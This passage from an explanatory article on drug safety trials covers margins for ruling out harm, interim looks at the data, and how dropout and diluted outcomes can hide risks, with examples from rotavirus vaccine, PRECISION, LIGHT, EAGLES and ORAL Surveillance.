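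The size of the increase that this much data can rule out depends on the participants' background risk. Suppose the comparison group also contributed 4,000 person-years. At a background rate of 20 events per 1,000 person-years, the trials would record about 160 events, enough to rule out an increase of about two-thirds with 90% power. That is slightly better than the old first stage. At a rate of 10 per 1,000, the trials would record about 80 events and could rule out only a doubling.

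### Looking at the data early

Investigators usually look at the results before a long trial ends, because patients should not go on taking a drug that is clearly harming them. Companies also want to know whether they can stop the trial early if the results are favourable. But each look at the data gives a drug with an unacceptable risk another chance to pass by luck.

A drug with a true ratio of exactly 1.3 has a 2.5% chance of passing a single test at 611 events. If the company also tests the first 122 events by the same standard, the chance of passing at least one test is about 4.6%, and more tests would raise it further.

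Fleming describes two ways to handle this in the diabetes trials. In one, the company tests the first 122 events against the 1.3 margin at the usual standard. The drug passes if the estimate is below 0.91, or about 58 events on the drug and 64 in the comparison group. If it doesn't pass, the company must set those events aside and collect 611 new ones, for a total of 733. Even then, with two independent tests at 2.5%, a drug whose true risk is exactly at the margin has a 4.9% chance of passing one of them.

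The other way is to count the first 122 events towards the final 611, so that the company needs only 489 more. In exchange, the first look has to meet a far stricter limit. Fleming sets this limit with a rule he devised with Peter O'Brien, which keeps the final test close to the usual standard. For the company to stop at 122 events, the estimate would have to be below 0.53, or about 42 events to 80, which means the drug would have to appear to cut heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths almost in half.

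Trials that test whether a drug works can also end too soon to assess its safety. If investigators stop as soon as the benefit is clear, they may miss harms that take years to appear. Fleming recommends strict limits on stopping early for benefit when long-term safety matters.

Investigators who repeatedly check for signs of harm run a different risk, that of stopping a trial of a harmless substance. They may reasonably accept more of these false alarms, as investigators did in a trial of a rotavirus vaccine.

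### Rotavirus vaccines

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in infants. The first vaccine against it in the US, RotaShield, went on sale in 1998. Surveillance over the next year linked the vaccine to intussusception (a bowel blockage), and the manufacturer withdrew it in October 1999. According to *Rotavirus Vaccines*, trials before licensing had shown signs of the problem but were too small to demonstrate it. Researchers later estimated the risk at between 1 in 4,670 and 1 in 9,474 vaccinated infants.

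Vaccine makers usually test a new product on 5,000 to 10,000 people before licensing, which is too few to reliably detect a harm that affects one extra infant in 10,000.

Merck was already developing another rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, and decided to test for intussusception before applying for a licence. Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, most of them Merck employees, describe the trial's design in *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (2008). They expected 50 cases per 100,000 infant-years without the vaccine and counted 102 days of risk for each infant, spread over three doses. Sixty thousand infants would then contribute about 16,800 infant-years, with only 8 cases expected among them.

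By the event formula, 8 cases are enough for a margin of about 10, the limit Merck proposed. The FDA's vaccine advisers unanimously approved that limit in May 2000. Heyse and colleagues acknowledge that they chose 10 because they expected so few cases. Ruling out a doubling would have taken 88 cases and about 630,000 infants, and a margin of 1.3 more than 4 million infants.

A tenfold increase would have been alarming. Over 102 days the background risk is about 1.4 cases per 10,000 infants, so multiplying it by ten adds nearly 13 cases per 10,000, roughly six to twelve times as many as RotaShield caused. The final limit would have been poor protection against another vaccine as risky as RotaShield, so the trial relied heavily on checks made while it was running.

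After each case, an independent safety board learned whether the infant had received vaccine or placebo. The board could recommend stopping the trial as soon as vaccinated infants had a statistically significant excess of cases in either the 42 days after a dose or the first 7 days, when most of the RotaShield cases had appeared. Merck deliberately did not correct for these repeated checks, which made the trial easier to stop.

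Heyse and colleagues simulated 10,000 trials for each of several levels of risk. A harmless vaccine had a 6% chance of triggering a false alarm and a 94% chance of passing. A vaccine that multiplied the risk by six or more would almost certainly have ended the trial early. When they simulated the patterns of risk that two government studies had found for RotaShield, the trial stopped in 85% of simulations for one study and 91% for the other. These figures may be optimistic, because if the true excess was one case per 10,000 infants, a vaccinated group of 35,000 would have had only three or four extra cases.

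With exactly 8 cases, the trial could pass only if no more than 4 were in the vaccine group, and a harmless vaccine has only a 64% chance of that. The plan therefore allowed Merck to add infants in groups of 10,000, up to a total of 100,000. The results from the first 60,000 did not meet the limit, and the trial finished with about 70,000 infants at more than 500 sites in 11 countries. Heyse and colleagues estimate that a trial of fixed size would have needed about 85,000. But a company cannot know in advance how long a trial that can be extended will take or what it will cost.

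The trial found a similar risk of intussusception with vaccine and placebo. Regulators still asked for studies after licensing, and two soon began, one with about 44,000 infants and one with about 90,000.

Even a much larger set of trials leaves some doubt. *Association Between Rotavirus Vaccination and Risk of Intussusception Among Neonates and Infants* combines 25 trials of several vaccines in 200,594 infants. Within 31 days of vaccination, there were 11 cases among 104,647 vaccinated infants and 9 among 95,947 given placebo. A crude calculation from these totals gives a relative risk of 1.12 (95% interval 0.46 to 2.70). At the upper limit, the vaccines would cause about one extra case per 6,300 infants, which is within the range of estimates for RotaShield.

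Makers of later rotavirus vaccines have gone back to smaller trials. *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* describes a trial of about 7,000 infants in India, with twice as many given the vaccine as the placebo. The vaccine group had 6 cases of intussusception, none within 112 days of a dose, and the placebo group had 2. A trial of that size could reveal a very large risk, but only surveillance after licensing can show whether the risk is as low as that of the established vaccines.

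### Studies that run late

The second stage protects patients only if companies finish it. The FDA calls a study that it orders after approval a post-marketing requirement. It also orders these studies to confirm a drug's benefit or to test the drug in children, and its published totals combine those with the safety studies.

At the end of September 2024, companies had 1,636 open postmarketing requirements, of which 70% were on schedule and 489 were off schedule (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule*). Of the 316 requirements the FDA set in the 2018 fiscal year, companies had completed 35%, and 24% were delayed.

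FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* counts a study with no patients as on schedule until its planned start date has passed. The deadlines may also be generous. In CenterWatch's *Nearly One-Quarter of Postmarket Trial Reports Were Late or Not Filed*, the drug safety researcher Jerry Avorn calls it "unconscionable" that the maker of Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, had nine years to complete a required trial. He notes that the study would not appear delayed for many years.

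Companies must also report their progress every year. In fiscal year 2024, the FDA did not receive 13% of the reports it expected, and another 9% arrived late. A company that misses a deadline for a required safety study without good cause breaks the law, and the FDA can take enforcement action.

Other figures are more favourable. A paper in *JAMA Network Open* found that companies had completed the studies assigned at approval for nearly nine in ten drugs, according to *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. A count of open studies makes companies look slower because it leaves out finished studies. In an earlier analysis, researchers calculated that companies had completed 54% of the studies dating from 2009 and 2010 after five or six years, and had not started 20%. RAPS reported that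 FDA officials objected because the researchers had mixed required studies with voluntary ones and ignored justified delays.

FDA's *The Seventeenth Review of the Backlog of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* shows that only 34 of the more than 1,600 studies outstanding in September 2007 were still open in late 2024. But the agency closes a study either when the company completes it or when the agency releases the company from the obligation. Releases account for 406 of the 1,525 studies closed at the FDA's drug centre. The FDA releases a company if the study is no longer feasible or useful, or if the company has withdrawn the product.

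In *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices* (September 2026), Hilzenrath analyzed FDA records for drugs and medical devices and found hundreds of follow-up studies behind schedule. One concerned Tavneos, a drug for a group of rare autoimmune diseases. Some of the FDA's experts had opposed approving the drug, partly because the company had provided only "limited safety data". The agency approved it in 2021 on condition that the company run another safety study to examine liver damage and other possible harms.

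By the autumn of 2025, the company had enrolled 21 of the planned 300 patients, Hilzenrath reports. By then, the FDA had identified dozens of cases of liver damage that the drug had possibly or probably caused. In April 2026, the FDA proposed to withdraw the drug's approval, in a notice that covers both the slow enrolment and the liver damage. Even if none of the 21 patients had suffered liver damage, the study could have ruled out only rates above 13%, at 95% confidence. With no cases among all 300 patients, it could have ruled out rates above 1%.

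## How a poor study makes a harmful substance look safe

A trial can record all the events its plan required and still make a harmful drug look safe. Careless conduct usually makes the drug and placebo groups look more alike. This makes it harder for a company to show that its drug works, but it can help the company in a trial meant to rule out harm, where the company wants the groups to look alike.

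Assuming at the outset that a drug is harmful makes it harder for a small study to show that the drug is safe, but it does not stop a poor study from making a harmful drug look safe. A large study that blurs the difference between the groups can still have a narrow confidence interval around the wrong number.

### Patients who stop and controls who start

Suppose a drug raises the rate of heart attacks from 20 to 30 per 1,000 person-years, a true ratio of 1.5. Soon after the trial begins, 40% of the drug group stop taking it, and their risk returns to normal. The average rate in the drug group is then

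0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 20 = 26 per 1,000 person-years

The trial measures a ratio of 26 ÷ 20, or 1.3. More generally, if patients spend a fraction *s* of their follow-up off the drug, a true ratio of *R* appears as 1 + (1 − *s*)(*R* − 1). If the same 40% stopped, on average, halfway through the trial, *s* would be 0.2 and the measured ratio would be 1.4.

Some patients in the control group may also start taking the drug, or one like it. If 10% do so from the beginning, the control rate rises to 21 and the measured ratio falls to 1.24.

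The table shows how this changes a company's chances, using the diabetes margins and event numbers. The top row is for a drug that lowers the risk by 25%, in a trial with 611 events. The other two rows are for the drug that raises the risk by 50%.

| Chance of the result the company wants | Everyone follows the plan | 40% stop the drug | 40% stop and 10% of controls start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good drug shows a benefit | 94% | 52% | 40% |
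| Harmful drug passes the first stage (margin 1.8) | 17% | 44% | 54% |
| Harmful drug passes the second stage (margin 1.3) | 0.01% | 2.5% | 9% |

These figures assume that patients who stop taking the drug are otherwise like those who continue. They also overstate the dilution if the drug does lasting damage, because the extra risk then continues after patients stop.

### The wrong patients or too little time

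Investigators can also miss a harm by enrolling people whom the drug is unlikely to hurt. A drug might double the risk of a heart attack in people with heart disease and have no effect on anyone else. The overall risk ratio in a trial would then be 1.5 if people with heart disease would have half of the heart attacks without the drug, but only 1.1 if they would have a tenth. Healthy volunteers also have fewer events, which makes a margin set as an absolute difference easier to meet.

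Short follow-up can also hide a harm. Rofecoxib, a COX-2 inhibitor, left the market in 2004 after a placebo-controlled trial in people with a history of bowel polyps. *Effects of Chronic Pain Medications on Cardiovascular Health* gives the rates of heart attack and stroke as 1.5 per 100 patient-years with the drug and 0.78 with placebo. The difference became significant only after 18 months. The drug may have raised the risk earlier, since evidence takes time to build up. But if a drug doubled the risk only after 18 months, a two-year trial would measure a risk ratio of about 1.25 and a five-year trial about 1.7.

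### Missing patients and blurred outcomes

When patients leave a trial altogether, nobody records what happens to them. This matters most if they leave for reasons connected with the harm. Suppose each group has 5,000 patients, and 150 have a heart attack on the drug and 100 on placebo. If 50 of the 150 (1% of the drug group) felt unwell and left before their heart attacks, the investigators would count 100 in each group and miss the whole increase.

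Badly defined outcomes can hide a harm in two ways. If investigators overlook the same share of heart attacks in both groups, the risk ratio stays the same but the difference in risk between the groups looks smaller. If they count indigestion as heart attacks, the false cases are equally common in both groups and pull the ratio towards 1. In *Statistical Considerations for Premarketing Risk Assessment*, FDA statisticians Levin and Soukup (2024) contrast an open question about "any medical problems since your last visit" with structured questions about a particular harm, such as the date, site and cause of a fracture.

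A combined outcome can dilute a harm even if every event in it is real. Suppose a drug raises the combined rate of cardiovascular death, heart attack and stroke from 10 to 15 per 1,000 person-years. If investigators also count hospital admissions for chest pain, which occur at a rate of 10 per 1,000 person-years with or without the drug, the rates become 20 and 25. The excess is still 5 per 1,000 person-years, but the ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.25. The added events also narrow the ratio's confidence interval, so the diluted estimate looks more precise.

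### Safeguards

In most large heart trials, a committee of specialists checks each suspected event against written definitions without knowing which treatment the patient received. This removes false cases and keeps the reviewers' expectations from biasing the count. However, the committee can review only the events reported to it, so it cannot make up for missing patients.

Fleming recommends setting performance standards before a trial starts, each with a target and a minimum acceptable level. In his example, the target is that no more than 2% of patients have missing outcomes for reasons that might be connected with the harm, and the minimum acceptable level is no more than 10%. Someone must check these figures during the trial, with a plan to correct problems or even stop the trial if it fails to meet the minimum. The 2% target is strict because heart attacks are uncommon enough for a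 few missing patients to change the result.

Investigators can avoid much of the loss to follow-up. Levin and Soukup advise them to treat stopping the drug and leaving the study as separate decisions, and to keep following everyone who has not explicitly withdrawn consent. Investigators can explain at the start that patients can stop the drug without leaving the study, and can make later visits short and few.

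Analysts can handle patients who stopped taking the drug in two ways. They can count every event in everyone randomised, which keeps the groups comparable but dilutes a harm that occurs only during treatment. Or they can count only events that happen during treatment or shortly afterwards. This avoids the dilution but no longer keeps the groups comparable, because patients who tolerate the drug badly may stop taking it before the harm appears. This method is also unsuitable for cancers and other harms that take years to develop.

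Counting only the deaths that occur during treatment can reverse a study's result. Levin and Soukup describe three trials that compared roxadustat, a drug for anaemia in kidney disease, with an older type of treatment, with 1,940 patients in each group. During treatment, 207 patients died on roxadustat and 232 on the older drugs, which looks slightly favourable to roxadustat. Over the whole study, 413 patients died in the roxadustat group and 369 in the other, and the hazard ratio was 1.17 (95% interval 1.02 to 1.35). The analysis of time on treatment had left out 206 deaths in the roxadustat group and 137 in the other. It had also pooled the three trials without comparing the groups within each one, so the omitted deaths may not explain the entire reversal.

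Levin and Soukup recommend analysing everyone randomised as standard and using the other analysis as a supplement. The evidence that a drug is safe is more convincing if it passes both analyses than if it passes only one, but neither can count events in patients whom nobody followed.

### Positive controls and the thorough QT study

Researchers can directly test whether a study could have detected a harm by including a positive control, a substance known to cause that harm. *Assessment of cognitive safety in clinical drug development* (Roiser, Nathan and colleagues, 2015) notes that alcohol can serve as a reference in driving studies because its effects are well known. If a driving test cannot distinguish drunk people from sober ones, a good score on a new drug is little evidence that the drug doesn't impair driving.

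Drug companies routinely use a positive control in the thorough QT study, which tests whether a drug delays the heart's electrical recovery. The QT interval on a heart tracing runs from the start of electrical activity in the main pumping chambers to the end of their recovery. Some drugs lengthen it, which can set off torsade de pointes, a sometimes fatal heart rhythm. Torsade is too rare to measure in an ordinary trial, so investigators measure the QT interval instead, usually in healthy volunteers and after correcting for heart rate.

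ICH's *The Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2005) counts a study as negative if the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit for the drug's largest average effect on the QT/QTc interval, compared with placebo at the same time point, is below 10 milliseconds. ICH is the body through which regulators and drug companies agree on common guidelines. Drugs that lengthen the average QT/QTc interval by about 5 milliseconds or less do not appear to cause torsade.

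Suppose the standard error is 1.5 milliseconds. The upper limit is then about 2.5 milliseconds above the estimate (1.645 × 1.5), so the drug passes if its estimated effect is below 7.5. At a single time point, a drug with a true effect of 5 milliseconds would pass about 95% of the time, one with a true effect of 7.5 would pass half the time, and one with a true effect of 10 would pass 5% of the time. In practice the test is somewhat stricter, because investigators use the largest of several measured effects.

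*Cardiac Safety Investigations* (2015) describes the usual four study groups, which receive the normal dose, a higher dose, a placebo or a positive control. The control is usually moxifloxacin, an antibiotic that lengthens the QT interval. Posture, meals, activity and time of day also alter the interval, and different readers may measure the same tracing differently. If the study fails to detect moxifloxacin's effect, investigators cannot trust its finding that the new drug has no effect.

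The positive control must not be too strong, because detecting a large effect does not show that the study could detect a small one. ICH's *E14 Q&As (R1)* (2012) accepts a control whose effect is clearly above 5 milliseconds or one whose effect is close to 5. If the control's peak effect is too large, investigators can check whether they detect its effect at times when it is closer to 5 milliseconds.

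Since a revision in 2015, companies have been able to use an analysis based on the drug's concentration in the blood. Analysts model how the QT interval changes with concentration, then predict the change at the highest concentration likely in patients, such as those whose kidneys clear the drug slowly. The upper end of the two-sided 90% confidence interval for that prediction must be below 10 milliseconds, which is equivalent to requiring a one-sided 95% upper limit below 10 milliseconds.

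This method analyzes all the measurements together and can use data from early trials that companies run anyway, so it may replace a separate thorough QT study. It can also omit a positive control if the volunteers reached concentrations well above those expected in patients, because a real effect should then have been large enough to see. The quality of the heart tracings still matters, because a measurement method that misses changes in the QT interval will miss them at any concentration. FDA's *E14 and S7B Clinical and Nonclinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation* (2026) records that ICH revised its advice on this analysis again in August 2026.

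A trial that counts heart attacks cannot include the same check, because giving patients a drug to cause heart attacks would be unethical. Its credibility depends on how well the investigators run it.

### PRECISION

The PRECISION trial compared celecoxib with naproxen and ibuprofen. Nissen reports that the investigators randomised 24,222 patients at 926 centres in 13 countries between 2006 and 2014, and excluded 141 of them, including 106 whom centres had enrolled fraudulently. The planners expected 40% of patients to stop taking their assigned drug, but 68.8% did. Because enrolment was slow and events were few, the investigators cut the target from 762 events to 580 among everyone randomised and 420 in the analysis of time on treatment.

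Celecoxib still met all the trial's criteria. The analysis of everyone randomised covered 30 months and included 607 cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks and strokes. The analysis of time on treatment covered up to 43 months and included 433 of these events.

| Comparison | Everyone randomised: hazard ratio (95% interval) | Time on treatment: hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Celecoxib and naproxen | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.13) | 0.90 (0.71 to 1.15) |
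| Celecoxib and ibuprofen | 0.85 (0.70 to 1.04) | 0.81 (0.65 to 1.02) |
| Ibuprofen and naproxen | 1.08 (0.90 to 1.31) | 1.12 (0.89 to 1.40) |

Patients took their assigned drug for an average of 20 out of 34 months of follow-up, or about 60% of the time. A true ratio of 1.5 would therefore have appeared as about 1.3, as in the earlier example. The same calculation in reverse raises the upper limit of 1.13 against naproxen to about 1.22, still within the margin of 1.33. The analysis of time on treatment is consistent with this, so dilution alone probably does not explain the result.

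Missing patients are a more serious weakness. Follow-up lost 27.4% of patients. About 23% withdrew consent, refused to continue or lost contact, which is more than twice Fleming's limit. Some of them may have left after the 30 months that the main analysis covered. Nissen acknowledges that patients may have left for reasons connected with the outcome.

About 1,850 patients were missing from each group. If those on naproxen had events at the same 2.5% rate as the rest of their group, they would have had about 46. By a rough calculation, the missing celecoxib patients would have needed about 92, twice as many, to push the hazard ratio above the permitted 1.12. That much bias is possible but unlikely, since similar shares of patients left all three groups.

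The celecoxib dose limits PRECISION's conclusion more than the dropouts do. Nine in ten patients had osteoarthritis, and regulatory restrictions kept their celecoxib at 200 milligrams a day, while doctors could raise the doses of the other two drugs. *Effects of Chronic Pain Medications on Cardiovascular Health* cites an analysis of six placebo-controlled trials in which celecoxib had a hazard ratio of 1.8 (1.1 to 3.1) at 200 milligrams twice a day and 3.1 (1.5 to 6.1) at 400 milligrams twice a day. PRECISION did not adequately test either of these doses. It also had no placebo group, so it could not show how any of the three drugs compares with taking none.

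The combined outcome also hides some uncertainty about heart attacks. The trial recorded 76 non-fatal heart attacks with celecoxib and 66 with naproxen, a hazard ratio of 1.14 (0.82 to 1.59), so it did not rule out a one-third increase.

In April 2018 the FDA's advisers voted 15–5, with one abstention, that PRECISION had demonstrated comparable cardiovascular safety. Pink Sheet reports that many who voted yes had reservations and wanted to know why so many patients had stopped treatment. The FDA added the result to celecoxib's label that June. The FDA's *CDER Statement* (2018) limited the finding to 100 milligrams twice a day and warned against extending it to higher doses.

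### LIGHT

The LIGHT trial tested a weight-loss pill that combines naltrexone and bupropion, sold as Contrave in the United States and Mysimba in Europe. The FDA had at first declined to approve the pill because it slightly raised blood pressure and heart rate, and then asked for a two-stage trial like those for diabetes drugs. To win approval, its maker, Orexigen, had to rule out a doubling of major adverse cardiovascular events (MACE) after about 87 events. It then had to rule out a 40% increase after 378 events. The first result was to stay secret until the trial ended.

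*Effect of Naltrexone-Bupropion on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* (Nissen, Wolski and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial that randomised 8,910 patients. The first analysis looked excellent, with 35 major cardiovascular events on the drug and 59 on placebo. The FDA approved the drug in September 2014 but complained that far too many people had seen the interim result, and ruled that the trial could no longer be used to exclude a 40% increase in cardiovascular risk. In March 2015 the result became public through an Orexigen patent that claimed a method of reducing cardiovascular risk. In May the trial's academic leaders recommended stopping it, and the companies agreed.

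Publishing early results can change the rest of a trial. Patients who hear that a drug protects the heart may leave the placebo group to get it, and doctors may judge symptoms differently.

| Analysis | Events on drug | Events on placebo | Hazard ratio (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of planned events | 35 | 59 | 0.59 (95%: 0.39 to 0.90) |
| 50% | 90 | 102 | 0.88 (99.7%: 0.57 to 1.34) |
| 64%, at the end | 119 | 124 | 0.95 (99.7%: 0.65 to 1.38) |

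After the first analysis, the drug group had 84 events and the placebo group had 65. The crude ratio for that period is about 1.3, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.9 to 1.8. The early benefit had not continued, although this does not show that the drug is harmful.

Nissen and colleagues do not conclude that the drug passed, even though the last two upper limits are below 1.4, because the plan did not allow an early test of the 1.4 margin. Another reason for caution is that many patients stopped taking the drug, which would dilute any increase in risk. Under the protocol, patients came off their tablets at 16 weeks if they had not lost 2% of their weight or if their blood pressure had risen persistently. After a year, only 37.5% of the drug group and 26.3% of the placebo group were still taking them. Judging by the published dropout figures, the drug group took the drug for roughly 40% of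 the follow-up, so a true ratio of 1.5 would have appeared as about 1.2.

The early advantage also came mostly from people who were no longer taking their tablets. At the first analysis, the drug group had 24 fewer events than the placebo group overall but only 7 fewer during treatment. Among patients who had stopped, the drug group had 1 cardiovascular death and the placebo group had 12. By the end of the trial, the hazard ratio during treatment was 0.99, but its 99.7% interval, from 0.52 to 1.87, was much too wide to exclude a 40% increase.

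EMA (2025), the European medicines regulator, concluded that studies of naltrexone-bupropion raised no concern about the heart for up to 12 months of use, but that safety beyond then remained uncertain. It required a new placebo-controlled trial, INFORMUS, as a condition of keeping the drug on sale. EMA expects results in 2028, fourteen years after the American approval. The trial may already be behind schedule, since Decentrialz's *Effect of naltrexone hydrochloride ER and bupropion hydrochloride ER combination*, a copy of its registry entry, lists 8,600 planned patients and an end date of July 2029.

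## What the large safety trials found

By 2020, companies had finished more than a dozen large trials designed mainly to rule out a particular harm. PRECISION met its margin, and LIGHT ended without a reliable result. Regulators removed or softened a warning after several other trials. But one drug failed its test, some drugs passed while showing signs of a different harm, and two trials of a gout drug gave conflicting results.

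### Risks excluded and warnings lifted

Long-acting beta-agonists relax the muscles around the airways, but people with asthma also need an inhaled steroid to treat inflammation in their lungs. In a pooled analysis of 19 trials with 33,826 patients, summarised by NEJM Clinician, those taking a beta-agonist had 3.5 times the odds of dying of asthma. One large trial that contributed to the concern did not require patients to take a steroid as well. It was unclear whether the danger remained when patients took both drugs.

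In 2011 the FDA required the manufacturers to test inhalers containing both drugs against inhalers containing only the steroid. Each of the three completed trials in adults and teenagers had about 11,700 patients and lasted 26 weeks. The investigators counted hospital admissions for asthma, intubations (the insertion of a breathing tube) and asthma deaths.

| Trial | Patients with events: both drugs, steroid alone | Hazard ratio (95% interval) | Margin |
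|---|---|---|---|
| Fluticasone with salmeterol | 34, 33 | 1.03 (0.64 to 1.66) | 2.0 |
| Budesonide with formoterol | 43, 40 | 1.07 (0.70 to 1.65) | 2.0 |
| Mometasone with formoterol | 39, 32 | 1.22 (0.76 to 1.94) | 2.0 |
| The three trials combined | 116, 105 | 1.10 (0.85 to 1.44) | None set |
| Fluticasone with salmeterol, ages 4 to 11 | 27, 21 | 1.29 (0.73 to 2.27) | 2.7 |

All four trials met their margins. In December 2017 the FDA removed its boxed warning, the most prominent kind, from inhalers that combine the two drugs. It kept the warning on beta-agonists sold alone and noted that the trials were not designed to show no increase in risk.

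Serious events were rare, so a margin of 2 is less lenient than it sounds. About 6 in 1,000 patients on a steroid alone had one within six months. At the combined upper limit of 1.44, adding a beta-agonist would cause 2.6 more per 1,000. Over the same period, about 16 fewer patients per 1,000 had an asthma attack with the beta-agonist than on a steroid alone. Most attacks needed at least three days of steroid treatment.

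The trials provided less evidence about deaths, which had prompted the original concern. Only two patients died of asthma, both on the combination, and that is too few to estimate a useful relative risk. The absolute numbers are more informative. Fleming's rough figure for salmeterol was 1.5 extra asthma deaths per 1,000 person-years, which would be about 12 extra deaths in the roughly 8,000 person-years that patients spent on the combination. The trials therefore ruled out an excess of that size, but only for patients like those who took part, because investigators had excluded anyone with a history of life-threatening attacks.

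EAGLES tested two drugs that help people stop smoking, varenicline (Chantix) and bupropion (Zyban), after case reports had linked them to suicidal behaviour and aggression. *Neuropsychiatric safety and efficacy of varenicline, bupropion, and nicotine patch in smokers* (Anthenelli, Benowitz and colleagues, 2016) describes the trial, in which 8,144 smokers were randomly assigned to one of the drugs, a nicotine patch or a placebo for 12 weeks. About half had a psychiatric disorder, which had to be stable. The main outcome covered 16 kinds of symptom, including agitation, panic, psychosis and suicidal thoughts. Most counted if moderate or severe, but anxiety and depression counted only if severe.

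The trial had no margin. Its planners chose about 2,000 people per treatment so they could estimate a 75% increase in risk to within 1.6 percentage points.

| Smokers | Placebo | Varenicline | Difference from placebo, in points (95% interval) | Bupropion | Difference from placebo, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No psychiatric disorder | 2.4% | 1.3% | −1.28 (−2.40 to −0.15) | 2.2% | −0.08 (−1.37 to 1.21) |
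| Psychiatric disorder | 4.9% | 6.5% | 1.59 (−0.42 to 3.59) | 6.7% | 1.78 (−0.24 to 3.81) |

Anthenelli and colleagues concluded that the drugs were highly unlikely to cause such events in more than 1.5% of smokers without a psychiatric disorder, or in more than 4% of those with one. The second figure is not very reassuring, because adding four percentage points to a placebo rate of 4.9% would nearly double the risk.

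The FDA removed the boxed warning about mental health from Chantix (varenicline) in December 2016 and took the same language out of Zyban's. It reasoned that the benefits of stopping smoking outweigh the drugs' risks. In the trial, smokers on varenicline had 3.6 times the odds of staying off cigarettes in the last four weeks of treatment as those on placebo. Without a preset margin for acceptable added risk, the agency had to weigh the whole confidence interval for that risk against the benefit. A more cautious regulator could have kept the warning for people with psychiatric disorders.

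Beard, Jackson and colleagues (2021) later calculated Bayes factors for the same data to distinguish evidence of no increase from a lack of evidence, in *Estimation of risk of neuropsychiatric adverse events from varenicline, bupropion and nicotine*. Here a Bayes factor is the probability of the data if the drug raises the risk by roughly the 75% that the planners had in mind, divided by the probability of the data if the drug has no effect. By convention, a value below one-third is evidence for no effect, and a value between one-third and 3 is inconclusive.

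For smokers without a psychiatric disorder, the Bayes factor was 0.08 for both drugs, so the data were about 12 times as likely if the drugs had no effect as if they raised the risk by the amount the analyst assumed. For smokers with a disorder, it was 0.52 for varenicline and 0.71 for bupropion, both inconclusive. The Bayes factors depend on the assumed increase, and if it is small enough, even the results for smokers without a disorder become inconclusive.

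The result for bupropion also depends on which symptoms count. *Antidepressants for smoking cessation*, a Cochrane review, included psychiatric events of any severity and concluded that bupropion increases them. More than 95% of its data on these events came from EAGLES. The two conclusions are compatible if most of the extra symptoms are mild. As in the asthma trials, the most serious outcome, in this case suicide, was too rare to test. None of the 2,016 people who took varenicline died by suicide. By the rule of three, this excludes only a rate above about 1 in 670.

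TRAVERSE tested testosterone gel in about 5,200 men aged 45 to 80 with low testosterone and either heart disease or a high risk of it. Lincoff and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2023 that 182 men on testosterone and 190 on placebo had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular causes. The hazard ratio was 0.96 (confidence interval 0.78 to 1.17), with the upper limit well below the margin of 1.5. On average, the men used the gel for only 22 of the 33 months they were followed, which would dilute any effect of the drug. Adjusting for this would raise the upper limit to about 1.26, still below the margin.

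In 2025 the FDA told companies to add the trial's result to testosterone labels and to remove language about heart attacks and strokes from the boxed warning. It also required a warning about raised blood pressure. The trial had found more irregular heart rhythms, kidney injuries and blood clots in the lungs among men on testosterone, but its main outcome did not include any of these.

### A risk that a trial could not exclude

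Tofacitinib (Xeljanz) treats rheumatoid arthritis by dampening the immune system. The FDA approved it in 2012 and required a safety trial, ORAL Surveillance, which compared two doses of tofacitinib with TNF inhibitors, an older type of drug. The 4,362 patients were all at least 50 and had at least one additional risk factor for heart disease. Ytterberg and colleagues published the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2022, after a median follow-up of four years.

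Major adverse cardiovascular events (MACE) occurred in 98 of 2,911 patients on tofacitinib (3.4%) and 37 of 1,451 on a TNF inhibitor (2.5%). The hazard ratio was 1.33 (confidence interval 0.91 to 1.94), so the upper limit exceeded the margin of 1.8. With so few events, the interval was wide, and the estimate would have had to be below about 1.23 for the upper limit to fall under the margin.

Tofacitinib therefore failed the safety test, although an ordinary test would have found no significant increase in these events. The failure does not prove that the drug causes heart attacks, because the trial had no placebo group and TNF inhibitors might instead protect the heart, perhaps by reducing inflammation. Either way, the difference matters to a patient choosing between the two drugs.

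The evidence on cancer was stronger. Cancers other than common skin cancers occurred in 4.2% of patients on tofacitinib and 2.9% on a TNF inhibitor, a hazard ratio of 1.48 (1.04 to 2.09). In 2021 the FDA strengthened tofacitinib's boxed warning and limited the drug to patients whom TNF inhibitors had not helped or had harmed. It applied similar restrictions to two related arthritis drugs, baricitinib and upadacitinib, which had not been through comparable trials. The agency considered the drugs similar enough that the makers of these two would have to show that their drugs did not carry the same risks.

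### One harm excluded and another found

SAVOR-TIMI 53 tested saxagliptin, a diabetes drug, in 16,492 patients who had heart disease or several risk factors for it. According to the FDA presentations that Chong introduced in 2018, 613 patients on saxagliptin and 609 on placebo had a major cardiovascular event over about two years. The hazard ratio was 1.00 (0.89 to 1.12), so the drug easily met the margin of 1.3.

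However, 289 patients on saxagliptin went into hospital with heart failure, compared with 228 on placebo, a hazard ratio of 1.27 (1.07 to 1.51). That is about 7 extra admissions per 1,000 patients, or 3.4 per 1,000 person-years. MACE did not include heart failure, and nobody had set a margin for it. The upper limit for MACE was consistent with about 4 extra heart attacks, strokes and deaths per 1,000 person-years, only slightly more than the excess of heart failure admissions that the trial found.

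Two trials of related drugs helped to assess whether the extra heart failure was a chance finding. In EXAMINE, 106 patients on alogliptin and 89 on placebo were hospitalized for heart failure, a hazard ratio of 1.19 (0.90 to 1.58). TECOS, a larger trial of sitagliptin, found no difference. The FDA added a heart failure warning to the labels of saxagliptin and alogliptin in 2016. In its later review, the FDA noted that EXAMINE was the shorter trial and that nobody knows whether longer follow-up would have produced a clearer result for alogliptin.

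The weight-loss drug lorcaserin (Belviq) left the market. CAMELLIA-TIMI 61 randomised 12,000 overweight or obese people at high risk of heart disease to lorcaserin or placebo and followed them for a median of 3.3 years. Bohula and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2018 that the hazard ratio for MACE was 0.99 (0.85 to 1.14), against a margin of 1.4.

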